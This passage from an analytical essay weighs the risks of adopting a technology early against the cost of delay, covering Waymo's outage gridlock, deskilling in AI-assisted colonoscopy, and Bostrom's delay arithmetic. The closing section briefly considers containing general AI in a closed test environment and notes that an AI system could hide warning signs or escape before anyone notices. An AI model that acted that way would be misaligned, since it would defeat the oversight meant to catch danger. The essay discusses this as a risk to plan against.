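The model is least convincing for technologies that save lives. It measures benefits as output for a household that lives forever and so could survive a 40-year wait for a cure. A real patient could die in that time, so the model leaves out much of what people lose by waiting for medical AI or safer cars.

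Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage. Governments could correct this by taxing use of the technology in each sector, or by keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough, a policy the paper calls a regulatory sandbox.

### What only deployment can reveal

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only through real use. Laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond, such as whether students stop trying once AI can write their essays.

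If only use could reveal the fault in the invented system, the regulator would learn nothing by waiting a year. Deploying the system would then be better than waiting even if it could never be withdrawn, because it would save 40 lives rather than 20. If the regulator could also withdraw it, the system would be worth trying at any chance of a fault up to 40%, even though the balance turns negative at 25%. At a 30% chance, for example, the system would on average cause a net 20 deaths in the first year and save 70 lives in the second.

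So the same uncertainty can justify either more or less caution than a positive risk balance requires. But deploying a system that is expected to cause deaths in its first year is the kind of experiment without consent that Koopman and Widen object to. Gans's model adds up benefits and harms, so it does not account for their objection.

### A fleet that fails together

Driverless cars are fairly easy to withdraw or modify after they are deployed. A company can take its fleet off the road, update the software in every car, or keep the cars out of bad weather, and Waymo has done all three.

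The same central control allows one fault to affect every car at once. Suppose that each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling on any day, independently of the others. On average one car stalls each day, and a tow truck can deal with it. Now suppose instead that the cars share a fault that has a one-in-1,000 chance each day of stalling all of them. The average is still one stalled car a day, but when the fault occurs the city has 1,000 cars to clear at once. The shared fault is also much harder to detect from past performance. After 500 days the first fleet would have had about 500 stalls, while the second would have a 61% chance of having had none.

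A mild version of this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city, affecting roughly 130,000 residents, according to Reuters' *Waymo to update software after San Francisco power outage snarls self-driving vehicles* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer and added to the gridlock. Waymo then paused its service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

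A queue like this can grow quickly. If remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and normally get 20, every car gets a prompt reply. If an outage raises the number to 150, the queue grows by 50 a minute, and after half an hour a car has to wait 15 minutes. Each car waits as a precaution, but together the waiting cars block the street. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could mean moving them in a particular order. Coordinating this is hard for a company that manages each car separately.

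Gridlock during one Saturday's power outage does little to offset an 82% fall in injury crashes. But the outage also took down mobile networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stalled in the streets. A patient can die if an ambulance is delayed, and a later software update can't undo that.

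Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives its cars more information about regional power outages, so that they can act more decisively at dark traffic lights. Such an update repairs every car quickly, but it can also spread a new fault quickly, as happened with the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses. Sending each update to a few cars first reduces that danger.

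A fleet also becomes harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. If most residents have sold their cars and most taxi drivers have found other work, a regulator who suspends the robotaxis leaves the city without much of its transport.

### Skills that may not come back

A hospital can quickly switch off an AI system, but its doctors may have lost some of their skill while using it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021, and afterwards used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations done there without AI in the three months before its introduction and the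 three months after.

Nineteen doctors, each with more than 2,000 previous colonoscopies, performed these 1,443 examinations. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjusting for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI help become less motivated and less focused without it.

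Other changes in the clinics could explain part of the fall. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which let them take more patients from waiting lists. Busier doctors may have looked less thoroughly, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

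Detection by the five women in the study fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while detection by the fourteen men fell only from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed.

If the loss is real, lack of practice is an unlikely cause, because the doctors still did nearly half their colonoscopies without AI. A loss of attention is a more likely cause, and it might also be easier to reverse. But if that is the cause, hospitals cannot protect doctors' skills just by scheduling some days without AI.

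Skill loss also affects the risk balance, because it lowers the human performance that people compare the AI with. When the Polish doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That is 29 more patients per 1,000 than they found without AI in the same months, but 31 fewer than before the AI arrived. Neither gap is statistically significant, but together they show how a hospital that compared AI days with AI-free days could credit the system with an improvement when the doctors might have got worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that skill loss could explain part of the benefit that earlier randomised trials found.

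The safest way to avoid counting doctors' lost skills in the AI's favor is to measure their performance before the AI arrives and use that as the comparator. But once their skills have declined, patients would get the doctors' current, weaker performance if the hospital withdrew the AI. A system could therefore have a positive risk balance today only because hospitals adopted it earlier. That balance would be a good reason to keep the system, but it wouldn't be evidence that adopting it was right.

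Later studies are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference small enough to be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate was 36.3% after they stopped, but after adjustment this was no different from their original rate.

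Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. But their measure leaves out small polyps, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase.

Two other studies also found no harm. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year study of 53 doctors. Those with high detection rates kept improving on examinations without AI, and the others did not change significantly. Doctors can improve over three years anyway, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who learned with AI did better later, but the study included only six doctors.

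None of this shows what happens to people who never learn to work without AI. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave 52 software engineers an unfamiliar coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest. The article also describes accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade and could no longer do several routine tasks when it was taken away. A doctor who has lost some concentration may recover it in a few months, but a hospital whose senior doctors all trained with AI would have nobody to teach others how to work without it.

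Keeping AI out of hospitals to preserve skills would also cause irreversible harm. HMP Global Learning Network reports a conference study in which 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between six months and three years after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% earlier, a difference of one cancer per 1,000 patients. Because the study compared different periods, better equipment or training may explain some of the difference. But if AI accounts for even half of it, a hospital that waited would have left some patients with cancers it could have prevented.

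### When nobody can correct the estimate

After a fleet failure or a decline in doctors' skills, people can still find out what went wrong and change what they do. If superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn that the estimated risk had been too low. If people survived but permanently lost control of AI, they might discover the error but be unable to do anything about it. In either case, people could act on a risk estimate only before the launch.

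A long record without disaster is also less reassuring about the risk of AI taking control than it is in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. METR rated the current risk as low mainly because today's systems are too weak to take control. Weaker systems may have been safe only for that reason, so their record is little evidence about the first system strong enough to take control.

This strengthens the case for waiting only if the wait brings information or makes the launch safer. Bostrom's recent models already allow for both, and in them the best choice is still usually to wait a few years. He had reached a very different conclusion in a 2003 essay on what he called astronomical waste. There he estimated how many people could one day live around other stars, and how many potential lives are lost while nobody settles there. Even on conservative assumptions, he put the loss at more than ten trillion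 potential lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom argued for safety over speed, even though the losses from delay seem to favor speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction wastes all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he concluded that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

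When weighed against ordinary deaths among people alive today, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about 16 months. The two answers differ by a factor of more than seven million, almost entirely because they count different people. Suppose that waiting 100 years would lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. On the person-affecting view, waiting would be a terrible choice, since almost everyone alive today would die before the launch. On the impersonal view, it would be an excellent one, because the delay would lose a ten-millionth of the billion years and gain, in expectation, a hundredth of the whole future.

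In his 2003 essay, Bostrom already recognised that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance safety against speed, because those people might live to enjoy the benefits only if technology advances quickly. In his 2026 paper, he cites the earlier result as showing that very long delays can be best from the impersonal perspective, but he conducts his analysis from the perspective that focuses on existing people.

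Someone unsure which view is right cannot easily compromise between them. Existing people can lose at most their own futures to a delay, but there are so many possible future people that giving each a millionth of the weight of someone alive today would still favour the long wait. Many people will therefore distrust the impersonal calculation, since it would let an extremely small change in risk outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth. But people who reject it can still think extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths. Even on the impersonal view, other threats to humanity would limit the wait, as they do in Binder's model.

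### Releasing a system in stages

A regulator who fears both delay and permanent mistakes can release a system to a few people first and stop if something goes wrong. Gans recommends this in his 2024 Oman Observer commentary, *The right way to regulate AI*, calling for small experiments with AI while people can still limit the damage. He also wants institutions to make AI easier to withdraw.

In the invented example, suppose the regulator deploys the system at a tenth of full scale in the first year, which is enough to reveal any fault, but nobody can withdraw this pilot later. On average, the pilot saves 2 lives in the first year. In the second year, full deployment of a sound system adds 80, and the continuing pilot of a faulty one subtracts 6. The average total is 76 lives saved, close to the 80 from waiting for a perfect study and well above the 40 from full deployment from the start.

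But a small pilot may not reveal the fault. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to the scale of use, so a pilot at a tenth of full scale has only a one-in-ten chance of finding it. With a pilot that size, the plan would save about 27 lives. The best first stage would save about 47, but it would be two-thirds of full scale, which is larger than what most people would call a pilot. Staged release is therefore most useful for harms that are common enough to show up early.

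Rare harms are harder to catch in a pilot. If a medical system seriously injures one patient in 10,000, a pilot with 1,000 patients will have no such injuries about 90% of the time. A national release to ten million patients would then injure about 1,000 people. A regulator can deal with this by expanding the pilot slowly and counting injuries after each stage, as long as someone has the authority to stop and has decided beforehand what would make them do so. Without such a rule, a company that already has a million customers is likely to find reasons to continue.

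Some failures appear only at scale. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they worked during smaller outages. They caused trouble when a large outage affected a large fleet, so a successful pilot with a few dozen cars would have been misleading. Pilots can also miss slow harms, since a one-year trial cannot show what happens to a generation of doctors who trained with AI.

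General AI poses a further problem because a company cannot confine the risk of extinction to one city, as it can a robotaxi trial. The stages would have to limit what the system can do and reach, for example by keeping it in a closed environment while researchers study it, as in the pause Bostrom recommends before deployment. The rule for stopping would have to be based on warning signs, because stopping after the harm occurred would be too late. The rule would fail if the system could hide those signs or get out of its test environment before anyone noticed them.
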